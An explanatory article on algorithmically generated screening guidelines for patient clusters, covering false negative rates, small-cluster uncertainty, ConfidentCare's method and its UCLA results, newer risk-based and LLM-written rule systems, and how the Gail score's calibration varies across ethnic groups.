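# Clinical guidelines generated for patient clusters: error rates, small clusters and fairness between patient groups

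## Screening guidelines, patient clusters and error rates

A screening guideline sets which people without symptoms get which test and what happens after each result. A breast cancer guideline, for example, sets the ages at which mammograms start and stop, the number of years between them, and whether a suspicious image leads to another test, a biopsy, or a return to the ordinary schedule. Health systems mostly apply a single guideline to nearly everyone. Alternatively, an algorithm can sort patients into clusters, which are groups with similar recorded features, and write a separate cluster guideline for each.

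Alaa, Moon and colleagues (2016) proposed a system of this kind for breast cancer in *ConfidentCare*. They objected that existing guidelines work well on average but give no guarantee for any particular subgroup of women. The objection is fair, and it also applies to cluster guidelines, because some people in a cluster may do much worse than the cluster's average.

### Who writes guidelines, and what they weigh

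The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of 16 volunteer experts, is the best-known author of screening guidelines in the United States. Most US health plans must cover the tests it recommends at no cost to the patient. The panel usually meets three times a year. It had not met for a year when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight new members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy adds eight new members* (2026).

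Professional societies and national programmes also write guidelines, and they disagree. USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) on breast cancer recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74. The UK programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for one every three years.

The USPSTF weighs benefits against harms without considering cost. Its modellers estimated that starting screening at 40 instead of 50 would avert 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. They also estimated that screening 1,000 women every two years from 40 to 74 would produce 1,376 false-positive results, and that about 14 of the women (4 to 37 across the models) would be diagnosed with a cancer that would never have caused them harm. The panel judged this a moderate net benefit. That judgment applies to the whole population of women at roughly average risk, and the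 balance of benefits and harms may be different for a woman whose risk is higher or lower.

### Counting errors among 1,000 people

To say that a guideline serves someone badly, one needs a way to count its mistakes. Payne, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, followed 49,948 screening examinations at one UK site. Scaled down to 1,000 women, their counts look like this:

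| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening led to a cancer diagnosis, or to a recall that found none | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| Screening led to no recall, or missed the cancer | 4 | 951 | 955 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom clinicians following the guideline send away as healthy. Here it is 4 out of 12, or about 33%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom these clinicians send for a diagnostic procedure such as a biopsy. Here it is 37 out of 988, or just under 4%. Prevalence is the share of people in the set who have the disease, here 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

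The two error rates have different denominators. Screening gave the right answer for 959 of the 1,000 women, but a rule that cleared every woman without looking at any images would have been right for 988. When a disease is this rare, overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure, and one has to look at the 12 women with cancer separately.

Real data do not fit the definitions exactly. Payne and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it within 40 months of the screen and before the next one. Half of those cancers were diagnosed more than two years after the screen, and some of them probably did not exist on the day of the mammogram, so 33% overstates what the radiologists overlooked. But they did not count cancers found at the next screen, some of which may have been visible the first time. Their false positives are recalls for further assessment, and many recalls end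 without a biopsy, so the strict false positive rate would be lower.

A rate computed from a sample also comes with a confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the observed counts at a stated confidence level. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of every 100 intervals computed from fresh samples would contain the true rate. For the whole UK cohort, with 614 cancers, the interval for the false negative rate runs from 30% to 37%. For just the 1,000 women in the table, with 4 of 12 cancers missed, a standard calculation (Wilson's method) would give an interval from about 14% to 61%. The precision of the false negative rate depends on how many people have cancer and hardly at all on how many are screened, and at this prevalence it takes more than 8,000 screens to include 100 people with cancer.

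### How one rule can fail some patients

Breast density is the clearest example of error rates differing between patient groups. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Radiologists sort breasts into four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. In the UK cohort, the false negative rate was 25% in the fattiest category, 27% in the next, 40% in the third and 49% in the densest. The intervals for the fattiest and densest categories, 14% to 36% and 38% to 60%, do not overlap.

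Women in the densest category also had more cancer, 16 per 1,000 against 7 in the fattiest category, and more false alarms. All of these women had the same test every three years. The cohort's overall rate of 33% is a poor estimate for any of the four categories.

In its 2024 statement, the USPSTF acknowledges that breast density lowers the accuracy of mammograms and raises the risk of cancer, and that nearly half of all women have dense breasts. It still makes no recommendation for or against adding ultrasound or MRI for these women, because the panel found too little evidence on whether the extra tests improve health. US mammography centres have had to notify patients about their breast density since 10 September 2024, according to the review *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach*. A woman may therefore learn that her mammogram is less reliable because her breasts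 are dense, but get no advice from the national guideline on whether to have further tests.

Lung screening has a similar problem, but it disadvantages different people. The 2021 US rule offers scans based on age and smoking history. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much life screening could add if everyone aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked received it. The rule captures an estimated 65% of that gain for White Americans and 37% for Hispanic Americans.

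A single guideline can be reasonable because it is easy to follow, and because the large mammography trials support a rule for the broad population far better than rules for subgroups. Only one of the trials behind the US estimates enrolled a significant proportion of Black women. Models suggest that screening Black women every year and other women every two years would narrow the gap in breast cancer deaths. But the US panel had no trial or observational evidence that yearly screening lowers mortality more than screening every two years in any group, and it kept one schedule for all women.

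### Three ways of dividing patients

Using more than one screening rule requires dividing patients into groups, and there are three quite different ways to do this.

Experts can define the groups. The USPSTF does this when it leaves women with BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene variants out of its recommendation, and cancer specialists do it when they choose treatment by tumour type or receptor status. Anyone with the patient's chart can apply such a definition and get the same answer. But these definitions usually use one characteristic at a time, while a patient may be 45 and Black, with dense breasts and a sister who had cancer. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, add that comparing many such groups one by one in trial data produces both false discoveries and missed ones.

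Statisticians can instead group people by the estimated benefit of an intervention. Some model each person's risk of the bad outcome and check how much the intervention helps at each level of risk, expecting that people at higher risk will usually gain more. Others model the benefit directly. Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that applied one or both approaches to randomised trial data. They judged claims that the benefit differed between people credible in 87% of cases for risk models and 32% for benefit models.

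In lung cancer screening, treating individuals equally can produce unequal results for groups. The American College of Chest Physicians recommends that people qualify if a prediction model estimates they would gain more than 16.2 days of life. Young and colleagues calculated that this threshold treats people with the same predicted benefit alike but captures only 26% of the life that screening could gain among Hispanic Americans, compared with 60% among African Americans.

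The third method uses patient features alone. A clustering algorithm groups patients with similar ages, test results, family histories and so on, without any information about who benefited from what. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (Acharya and Yener, 2026) compared clusters of this sort with groups built from estimated benefit, on two US health datasets. The benefit-based groups were more uniform internally, as expected, but they did not lead to consistently better decisions about whom to prioritise, and no difference between the methods was statistically significant. Policies that scored about the same sometimes picked out different people, which is a concern for patients whose care depends on the choice of policy.

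Clusters are attractive because a doctor can often describe them ("older women, several infections, never screened before"). Their weakness is that patients with similar records can still differ in ways that matter for screening. For example, two women can be alike on thirty recorded features when only one of them has a tumour.

Health researchers are already working along these lines:

- The US WISDOM trial of breast screening, which Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, describes, sorted women into four risk groups with schedules that ranged from no screening before about age 50 to two screens a year.
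- Researchers in China, in *Identifying Data-Driven Clinical Subgroups for Cervical Cancer Prevention With Machine Learning* (2025), sorted more than half a million women into five subgroups and proposed three levels of priority among them, with the two subgroups at highest risk first in line for a close examination of the cervix (colposcopy).
- A national survey in Iran yielded five clusters of risk factors for chronic disease, and *Clustering patterns of behavioral and metabolic risk factors for noncommunicable diseases* recommends using them to set prevention priorities in place of one uniform strategy.

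WISDOM's groups come from risk models and not from clustering, a distinction that news coverage of "personalised screening" tends to lose.

### A cluster is not a patient group

Here, a patient group is a set of people who share a characteristic defined in advance, such as sex, age band, ethnicity or disability. A cluster is a set of patients that an algorithm put together because their records were similar. Every patient belongs to one cluster and several patient groups, and a fairly large patient group will normally have members in every cluster.

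A cluster may contain very few patients from a particular group. In the Chinese cervical data, the women whose tests had found an abnormality fell into four clusters of between 1,642 and 3,770 women. These clusters contained only 15, 30, 29 and 20 non-Han women. If those women had cancer about as often as the rest of their clusters, each cluster would contain one or two non-Han women with cancer, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

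Designers of a cluster guideline may set an error limit, η, which is the highest false negative rate they allow in a cluster. Meeting this limit in every cluster does not guarantee meeting it in every patient group. Suppose η is 10% and a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 women includes 120 with cancer. Screening misses 12 of the cancers, exactly 10%, so the cluster meets the limit. But if 20 of the 120 women with cancer belong to an ethnic minority, and 8 of the 12 missed cancers are theirs, the minority's false negative rate is 40% and everyone else's is 4%. If the same thing happens in two more clusters, all three meet the limit even though screening has missed 24 of the minority's 60 cancers.

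### Where harm can hide

That example shows one of three ways in which a cluster guideline can look sound and still do harm. Cluster averages can hide the results of a patient group within those clusters. Often nobody can check whether this has happened. Payne and colleagues had ethnicity records for only 59% of their UK cohort, and 95% of the women with a record were White, so they could learn almost nothing from their data about how well mammograms worked for women of other ethnicities.

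A cluster can also have too few cases. If 500 women in the UK cohort had formed their own cluster, with 6 cancers among them, and screening had missed all 6 instead of the expected 2, the overall false negative rate would have risen only from 33.4% to 34.0%, too little for readers to notice. Looking at the cluster separately helps only to a limited extent, because a rate based on so few cancers is imprecise. When Payne and colleagues split the densest category by age, there were 1,108 women over 60, and screening missed 10 of their 24 cancers. The interval for that rate ran from 22% to 61%. Even a study of almost 50,000 women could not show whether mammograms worked about as well for this group as for the average participant or far worse, and each further division of the patients makes the problem bigger.

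The remaining danger is that the cluster would not reappear in new data. Expert definitions stay the same from one hospital to another, but clusters depend on the recorded features, the patients in the dataset, the algorithm and sometimes the random numbers it started from. Acharya and Yener cite a comparison of subgrouping algorithms in three trials of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, in which the make-up of the subgroups often changed with these choices. *Identifying clusters of multimorbid disease*, a review of 125 papers on which illnesses occur together, is more encouraging. It found fairly consistent clusters across different techniques, though they varied with the age and sex of the people studied.

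Common algorithms such as K-means assign every new patient to the nearest existing cluster, even when the fit is poor, so a recommendation based on an unstable cluster looks as firm to the clinician as any other. If the cluster arose by chance in the original data, even a carefully measured error rate applies only to the patients in that data and cannot be relied on for new ones.

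## How a separate guideline is built for each cluster

ConfidentCare is still the clearest example of how an algorithm turns patient records into several guidelines, because Alaa and colleagues published the whole procedure, including how it measures similarity, when it stops dividing patients, and the maximum number of clusters a dataset can support. The paper dates from 2016, and most comparable systems built in 2025 and 2026 do not use clusters.

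### The inputs

The algorithm needs patient records, an error limit and a confidence level. The records hold each woman's features, such as age, breast density and family history, the scores from any mammograms, ultrasounds or MRI scans she had, and whether she turned out to have cancer.

The error limit η caps the false negative rate in every cluster. If a guideline misses 1 of the 20 cancers in a cluster, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be above 10%. The designers therefore also choose a confidence level, 1 − δ, which is how sure they want to be that a cluster's true rate is under η. The chance they accept that it is above η is δ.

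Choosing η, the cap on the share of cancers missed, is a value judgment that data can't settle, like those a guideline panel makes when weighing benefits against harms. Setting it to 0.1 means accepting that up to one cancer in ten may go undetected in each cluster. ConfidentCare at least makes that judgment visible as a single number. It has no matching cap on false positives.

### Measuring how similar two women are

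A clustering algorithm needs a rule for the distance between two patients. ConfidentCare uses

d(x, x′) = β‖x − x′‖ + (1 − β)|G(x) − G(x′)|, with β = 0.75.

x and x′ are the recorded features of two women, and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them, with each feature as a coordinate. G is the Gail score, a widely used American estimate of a woman's chance of developing breast cancer, based on her age, reproductive history, earlier biopsies and close relatives with the disease. The distance between features gets three quarters of the weight, and the difference in Gail scores gets one quarter.

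Suppose Anna and Beth are 0.2 apart on their features and 0.4 apart on the Gail score. Their distance is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. Anna and Carol are 0.3 apart on their features but have the same Gail score, so their distance is 0.225. The algorithm treats Carol as the closer match even though her features are less similar to Anna's than Beth's are. The weights reflect each term's influence only if both terms are on similar scales. A five-year risk written as a fraction, such as 0.01 or 0.03, would hardly affect the total unless it was rescaled first.

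ConfidentCare therefore falls between grouping patients by features alone and grouping them by a prediction. The Gail term groups women at similar risk together, which should make a shared guideline more sensible. However, the Gail score is less reliable for some groups of women, and any error in it also affects the clusters.

### Splitting clusters and growing trees

The algorithm starts with all the women in one cluster and tries to divide it:

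1. It takes the woman with the lowest Gail score and the woman with the highest as the starting centres of two new clusters.
2. It assigns every woman to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats this until the assignments settle. This is the K-means method with two clusters.
3. It grows a decision tree for each new cluster, using a routine called ConfidentTree.
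4. It checks whether each tree meets the error limit at the chosen confidence level. If both do, it tries to divide each part again. It stops when any further split would leave a cluster whose tree fails the check.

K-means often starts from random centres, so it can give different clusters each time it is run. Starting from the two extremes of risk removes this source of arbitrariness.

The decision tree is the guideline for that cluster. It is a series of questions about test results, and each branch ends in either a return to routine screening or a referral. In a hypothetical cluster of older women with fatty breasts, the tree might begin with a mammogram, clear women with low scores, refer those with high scores, and send the rest for an ultrasound. A tree for younger women with dense breasts might skip the mammogram and start with an ultrasound or MRI. The trees can only recommend tests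 that can be evaluated from the records, and the records contain only the tests that doctors chose to order.

The system assigns a new patient to the cluster whose centre is nearest to her and applies that cluster's tree. This step uses her features and her Gail score, so a clinic can do it before ordering any new test. However, a woman who has never had a mammogram has no recorded breast density, and the clinic would need a way to fill in the missing value.

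Once the algorithm has split a cluster, it never reconsiders the split. Decision trees often have the same weakness. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) explains that choosing the split that looks best at each step can produce a worse tree overall, while exact searches for the best tree scale poorly to deep trees and large datasets. ConfidentCare may miss a better division because an early split ruled it out.

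### As many clusters as the error limit allows

The splitting procedure is a practical way of attacking this optimisation problem:

maximise M, the number of clusters,

subject to Pr(FNRⱼ ≤ η) ≥ 1 − δ for every cluster j = 1, …, M.

FNRⱼ is the false negative rate in cluster j under that cluster's own tree. The aim is to divide the women into as many clusters as possible while the designers can still be confident that each cluster's tree misses no more than the permitted share of cancers. The procedure may not justify that confidence.

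The objective favors more clusters, whether or not the women in them are better off. It assumes that more clusters mean better-tailored care, which is plausible because a tree written for fewer and more similar women has more freedom to fit them. But with η at 10%, a cluster whose own tree misses 9% of its cancers still passes, even if a single guideline would miss only 3% of them.

Alaa and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of clusters:

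M ≤ m / N*.

Here m is the number of patients in the data and N* is the smallest number of patients a cluster needs to satisfy the error limit at the chosen confidence level. If m is 10,000 and N* is 1,000, there can be at most ten clusters. N* rises when the designers lower η or require more confidence, so stricter safety requirements allow fewer clusters.

A simplified calculation shows how many women a cluster needs if its tree misses no cancers. To conclude with 95% confidence that the tree's true false negative rate is at most 10%, the cluster must include at least 29 women with cancer, because a tree with a true rate of 10% would catch all 29 cancers slightly less than 5% of the time. For a limit of 2%, it must include at least 149. If 8.33% of the women have cancer, as in the data Alaa and colleagues used, a cluster needs about 350 women for the 10% limit and about 1,800 for the 2%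 limit. It needs more if the tree misses any cancers or learned its rules from the same patients.

### The test on UCLA records

Alaa and colleagues tested ConfidentCare on the records of 25,594 patients at UCLA, about 2,130 (8.33%) of whom had cancer. This rate is about seven times that in the UK screening cohort, so probably many of these women were not typical participants in routine screening.

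With η at 0.1, the run they illustrate ended with four clusters. With η at 0.02, the algorithm found no division that satisfied the limit. A shortage of patients is probably not the whole explanation, since the simplified calculation above would leave room for up to 14 clusters at 2%. If every cluster missed at most 2% of its cancers, the guideline as a whole would also miss at most 2%, and in the published comparison neither ConfidentCare nor a single tree for everyone came close to that:

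| | ConfidentCare | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 5.12% | 5.01% |
| False positive rate | 3.70% | 4.88% |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 women | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| False positives per 1,000 women | 34 | 45 |

The last two rows apply the published rates to 1,000 women, assuming the UCLA prevalence. If the rates held across all 25,594 patients, the cluster guideline would refer about 277 fewer women unnecessarily than the single tree and miss two or three more cancers. The difference in missed cancers is small enough that it could be due to chance. The main result is the reduction in false positives, which many women would probably welcome.

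The false positive rate fell from 4.88% to 3.70%, a reduction of about 24%. The paper gives the gain as 31.91% because it divides the difference by the lower rate, (4.88 − 3.70) / 3.70, instead of the starting rate. In the abstract of the journal version, Alaa and colleagues describe "a reduction of 31%" in the false positive rate, and van der Schaar and Maxfield (2022) repeat the figure on their laboratory's website. A 31% reduction would have lowered the rate to about 3.4%.

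Both texts also cite the figure as evidence that ConfidentCare outperforms current clinical guidelines. However, the 4.88% comes from a single decision tree, not from the guidelines that doctors were following. Comparing ConfidentCare with a single tree shows what the clusters add, but not how many false positives a hospital would avoid by replacing its existing guideline.

The UCLA false negative rate of about 5% is not comparable with the 33% in the UK cohort, because the UCLA patients had mammograms, ultrasounds, MRI scans or some combination, while the UK women had mammograms. The UK figure also includes cancers diagnosed up to 40 months after the screen.

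ConfidentCare chooses which tests a woman should have but not how often she should have them, which Alaa and colleagues left for future work. Van der Schaar and Maxfield pair it with DPScreen, a system from the same laboratory that identifies the best time to screen each patient. They also criticise clustering on features alone and argue that it is better to group patients by their likely outcomes. ConfidentCare does this to a small extent, through the Gail term in its distance measure.

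### A 2026 system that still forms clusters

The recent method most similar to ConfidentCare is Acharya and Yener's framework, which groups people into clusters and then ranks the clusters by priority for an intervention. ConfidentCare instead builds a decision tree for each cluster. Acharya and Yener use data on diabetes and sleep problems.

The method first splits the data in half. On the discovery half, the algorithm forms clusters from patient features, estimates the average gain in each cluster from a change such as no longer being obese, and ranks the clusters by that average multiplied by the number of eligible people. The clusters and ranking are then fixed. Each person in the evaluation half joins the nearest cluster, and people in higher-ranked clusters get priority until the budget, set at 70% of eligible people, runs out. Because the evaluation half plays no part in building the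 clusters or the ranking, it gives a fairer test than reusing the same patients would.

One version of the framework lets a cluster into the queue only if its benefit remains positive after a penalty for uncertainty. The cautious estimate is

average benefit − 2[√(2s²L / n) + 7L / (3(n − 1))], where L = log(2K / δ).

Here n is the number of eligible people in the cluster, K is the number of clusters, δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the estimates is too optimistic, and s² is the variance of the individual benefits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With four clusters, δ = 0.05, and individual benefits that have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a cluster of 1,000 people passes if its average benefit exceeds about 3.4 percentage points, while a cluster of 100 people needs an average benefit above about 27 percentage points.

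Such a penalty protects against acting on noise, but its effect on a small cluster depends on what happens to clusters that fail the check. In ConfidentCare, women who are too few to support their own tree stay in a larger cluster and share its guideline. In Acharya and Yener's framework, people in a cluster that fails get no priority, even if they would have benefited. In some of their experiments no cluster passed, so the policy recommended nothing for anyone. Their alternative is a statistical model that pulls each cluster's estimate towards the average of all clusters. A cluster passes if its probability of a positive benefit is at least 90%. This check was less strict and mostly left the original priorities unchanged.

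They also tried fuzzy clustering, which gives each person a share in every cluster, for example 60% in one and 40% in another. This describes people near a boundary more accurately. But most versions assign each person to the cluster with their largest share in the end, so some people who influenced a cluster's estimated benefit do not receive its recommendation. A different clustering algorithm had the highest estimated score in each of the three experiments.

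### Screening by individual risk

Most of the newer work on screening estimates each person's risk and adjusts the schedule to it. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026) describes this as a shift from schedules based mainly on age to schedules where the frequency of screening and any extra imaging depend on a woman's estimated risk. Deep learning models can now estimate that risk directly from mammograms, often more accurately than older models based on demographic and lifestyle factors. A 2016 system had to rely on a risk score such as Gail.

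Researchers have applied the same idea to other cancers. *Incentivising Personalised Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2025) uses a probabilistic network to estimate a person's chance of having bowel cancer. If the chance exceeds a threshold, the person gets a stool DNA test, and a positive result leads to a colonoscopy. The policy comes from a model that weighs comfort, cost, complications and the information each test provides. For lung cancer, *Reasoning Language Model for Personalized Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) trains a language model to estimate a patient's risk of cancer within a year from a questionnaire and successive scan reports.

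*Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (2026) addresses the timing of screening, which ConfidentCare left open. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for making repeated decisions when the true situation is hidden, in this case whether a person has cancer and at what stage. Each scan gives imperfect evidence that updates the model's estimate, and the policy uses this estimate to determine whether to scan again now or wait. The usual approach finds the best policy for one assumed set of probabilities, which can go wrong if cancers grow faster or scans miss more than assumed. The robust version allows for such errors. Its schedules vary with sex, smoking history and the estimated state of the disease, but the method does not look for clusters of patients.

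None of these four systems assigns people to clusters. Using individual risk avoids the problem of a woman who falls between two clusters and gets the guideline of whichever centre is slightly nearer. But checking the results still requires groups, because a false negative rate can only be calculated for a set of people. ConfidentCare's clusters are the obvious groups to check, whereas the evaluator of an individual risk model has to choose which groups to examine.

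*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) keeps the error limit but doesn't use clusters. It trains a model that updates its policy round by round while keeping the false negative rate under a fixed limit. In its breast cancer experiment, the model classifies cases as malignant or benign, and a single adjustable number controls how readily it answers "malignant". Raising the number reduces missed cancers, so the algorithm can raise it until the limit is met, though false alarms may increase. But the number is the same for every patient and the limit applies to the rate across all of them, so a patient group with a far higher rate could again go unnoticed.

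### Rules that create their own groups

Some systems learn the groups and the recommendations together. A policy tree sorts patients using a series of questions about their features, and those who reach the same end point form a group and get the same recommendation. Unlike a cluster, the group has an explicit definition, such as "over 75 with poor kidney function", so anyone can check whether a patient belongs to it.

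*An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (2025) applies this method to patients with a narrowed heart valve, which can be replaced through open surgery (SAVR) or through a catheter (TAVR). The researchers used records from a hospital in Hartford to estimate how each patient would have done under either procedure, then learned a tree that divides the patients into five subgroups and recommends one procedure for each. The pattern held in four of the five subgroups at a second hospital, but the comparison there is harder because that hospital used the catheter procedure far more often than surgery.

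All such methods learn from doctors' past decisions, which may have depended on things missing from the record, and more data cannot solve this problem. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives simple rules for choosing hepatitis C drugs in patients who also have HIV, and states that the rules are credible only if, within each group, nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors ordered MRI scans mainly for women who worried them for unrecorded reasons. The data would then show many cancers among women who had scans, and an algorithm could misjudge what a scan would find in other women with the same recorded features. The paper also treats a learned rule as a baseline from which a doctor may depart, which is how most clinicians already use guidelines.

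### Language models that write the rules

Researchers use large language models to produce executable rules in two ways. Some translate existing guidelines into code. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer from NICE, the body that writes national clinical guidelines for England and Wales. The model first lists the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and finally writes the logical rules. One rule recommends considering an urgent CT scan for someone aged 60 or over with weight loss and at least one of seven other symptoms.

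Clinicians judged most of the translations correct. On 20 invented patient cases, the system scored 82.5% on F1, which combines the share of its recommendations that were right with the share of the right recommendations that it made. Invented rules were rare, and the most common error was leaving something out, such as the word "urgent". In a screening guideline, losing a word like this could change who gets a test or how soon.

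In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale. They turned 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small programs and used them to train a medical language model. On guidelines not seen in training, the model chose the right action in 68% of cases, up from 59% before. On pairs of cases in which one changed detail should alter the recommendation, it got both cases right only 51% of the time. For now it seems safer to run the programs than to rely on a model trained on them.

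Neither system forms clusters or learns from patient records, so if the original guideline serves some women badly, a perfect translation will serve them equally badly.

Other systems use language models to write new rules from patient data. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model statistical summaries of the data and medical background on each variable, and asks it to write one program that classifies all patients. The model then revises the program in small steps in response to its errors, and the system keeps the earlier valid versions so that people can trace how the rules changed. The method performed about as well as leading alternatives overall and did best when data were scarce or one outcome was rare, so it could be useful for cancer screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

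The most useful comparison with ConfidentCare is AgentScore, which the same laboratory presented ten years later in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026). AgentScore writes a short checklist with one point for each item. A language model proposes rules from a fixed set of permitted forms, and it is given only summary statistics, not individual records. Ordinary code then tests each rule on patient data and rejects any that predicts poorly or largely duplicates one already accepted. A second language model removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist, again with tests on data at each step.

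One of the resulting checklists identifies people with cystic fibrosis who are at high risk of dying. It gives one point each for lung function at or below 50% of the expected value, lung function at or below 30%, a fall of at least 15% from the best result in five years, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A patient whose lung function is at or below 30% meets both lung function criteria and so qualifies on that basis alone, while other patients need two of the other three criteria. A doctor can apply the rule without a computer and see why a patient qualified.

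Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUROC of 0.71. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Logistic regression reached 0.72 and a decision tree 0.73, so the simple format reduced performance only slightly. When a language model wrote the rules without the tests on data, the average fell to 0.59, which suggests that testing the rules matters at least as much as the model's medical knowledge. In two further comparisons, checklists trained at one institution and tested at another predicted outcomes better than established clinical scores.

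AgentScore has no equivalent of η. It sets the cut-off for "high risk" by maximising Youden's J, which is the share of cases caught minus the false positive rate. A rise of one percentage point in the false negative rate therefore counts the same as an equal rise in the false positive rate, although most people would consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Its checklist applies to everyone, and it sets no limit on errors in any subgroup. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that they do not enforce fairness between demographic groups, and call for subgroup validation before anyone uses such a checklist on patients.

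## Checking the data that clusters and error rates rest on

Validating a guideline in subgroups means comparing its recommendations with what the records show happened to the patients. Faults in those records distort both the clusters and the error rates needed to detect a bad cluster. The distortion is usually worse for some patient groups than for others, so an evaluator has to check the records before trusting any error rate.

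### The Gail score beyond white women

ConfidentCare uses the Gail score when it assigns women to clusters. According to *Assessing risk of breast cancer in an ethnically South-East Asia population*, the score was first developed with data from white American women who attended regular screening. The US National Cancer Institute now publishes it as the Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, with adjustments for other ethnic groups.

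The tool starts from the average rate of breast cancer among women of the same age and ethnicity, then multiplies it according to each woman's own risk factors. Either the rate or the multipliers can be wrong for a group. *Evaluating breast cancer risk projections for Hispanic women* (Banegas, Gail and colleagues, 2011) checked both in 6,353 Hispanic women from a large American health study. The tool predicted 110 breast cancers, and 130 occurred. About half of the gap came from out-of-date cancer rates. The multipliers, which come from data on white women, were also inaccurate. Each step up in the number of earlier biopsies multiplied the Hispanic women's risk by 1.71, while the tool uses 1.27. But the tool underestimated risk by just as much for white women, so a score can be too low without favouring one group over another.

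McCarthy, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared more groups in *Validation of Breast Cancer Risk Models by Race/Ethnicity*. They followed 122,556 women who had mammograms at three US health systems, 1,734 of whom developed invasive breast cancer within five years. "High risk" in the table means a five-year risk of at least 1.67%, the usual US threshold for considering preventive drugs.

| Gail tool | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
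|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who developed cancer | 1,411 | 209 | 32 | 54 |
| Cancers observed for each one predicted | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.98–1.08 | 0.96–1.24 | 0.49–0.98 | 1.17–2.00 |
| Share of all women rated high-risk | 27% | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of women with later cancer rated high-risk | 41% | 32% | 6% | 0% |

The tool did worst for Asian women, who developed 59% more cancers than it predicted. It rated none of the 54 who developed cancer as high-risk. It predicted slightly too few cancers for Black women, though this could be chance, and too many for Hispanic women. The score was also weak for everyone, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

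Other studies disagree even about whether the score overestimates or underestimates risk. The meta-analysis *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk* concluded that the score may overestimate Asian women's risk about twofold. Breast cancer is less common in most of Asia than among Asian Americans, which may explain the conflict. For Hispanic women born outside the United States, the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool* page warns of underestimates, while the review *A way forward for cancer prevention therapy* reports that a Hispanic version of the model gave overestimates. An evaluator therefore has to check the score in the population that will use the guideline, rather than rely on published findings about an ethnic group in general.

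The Gail tool used to be less accurate for Black women. *Projecting individualized absolute invasive breast cancer risk in African American women* (2007) describes a separate model built from the records of 1,607 Black women with breast cancer and 1,647 without it. That model put 30.3% of Black women at or above the high-risk threshold, compared with 14.5% under the Gail tool. The developers of the Gail tool later revised it using this work. The papers that Alaa and colleagues cite for their Gail score all predate the revision, so the UCLA clusters may be based on the older formula.

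### Newer scores

Recent work on risk-based screening often uses the risk score of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US network that pools screening records. According to BCSC, version 3 of the score uses age, race and ethnicity, family history, breast density, earlier benign biopsies, body mass index and age at first birth. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* explains that the WISDOM researchers chose the BCSC score partly because its developers had built and validated it on more than a million women of many ethnicities. Alagoz, Lu and colleagues (2026) used version 3 to simulate risk-based schedules in *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US*.

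A newer score still needs checking in each group. When McCarthy and colleagues tested version 2, Black women developed 32% more cancers than it predicted, a larger error than the Gail tool's 10%. *Performance of the IBIS/Tyrer-Cuzick model of breast cancer risk* reports that the Tyrer-Cuzick score was accurate for most groups, but that Hispanic women developed 75 cancers for every 100 it predicted.

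Models that read mammograms directly may do better. Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025), in *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, tested one on 206,929 women in British Columbia. It had an AUROC of 0.78 overall and 0.77 among East Asian women. The researchers knew the race of only 57% of the women. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks people, so a model can rank the women within a group correctly and still give all of them scores that are too low.

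### How a low score moves women into the wrong cluster

Suppose a woman's recorded features lie 0.32 from the centre of a low-risk cluster and 0.30 from the centre of a high-risk one. The two centres have Gail scores of 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her correct score is 0.5. ConfidentCare gives features three quarters of the weight and the score one quarter, so her distance is 0.315 to the low-risk centre and 0.25 to the high-risk centre, and she joins the high-risk cluster. If the tool gives her a score of 0.3 instead, the distances become 0.265 and 0.30, and she joins the low-risk cluster even though her features are closer to the high-risk centre.

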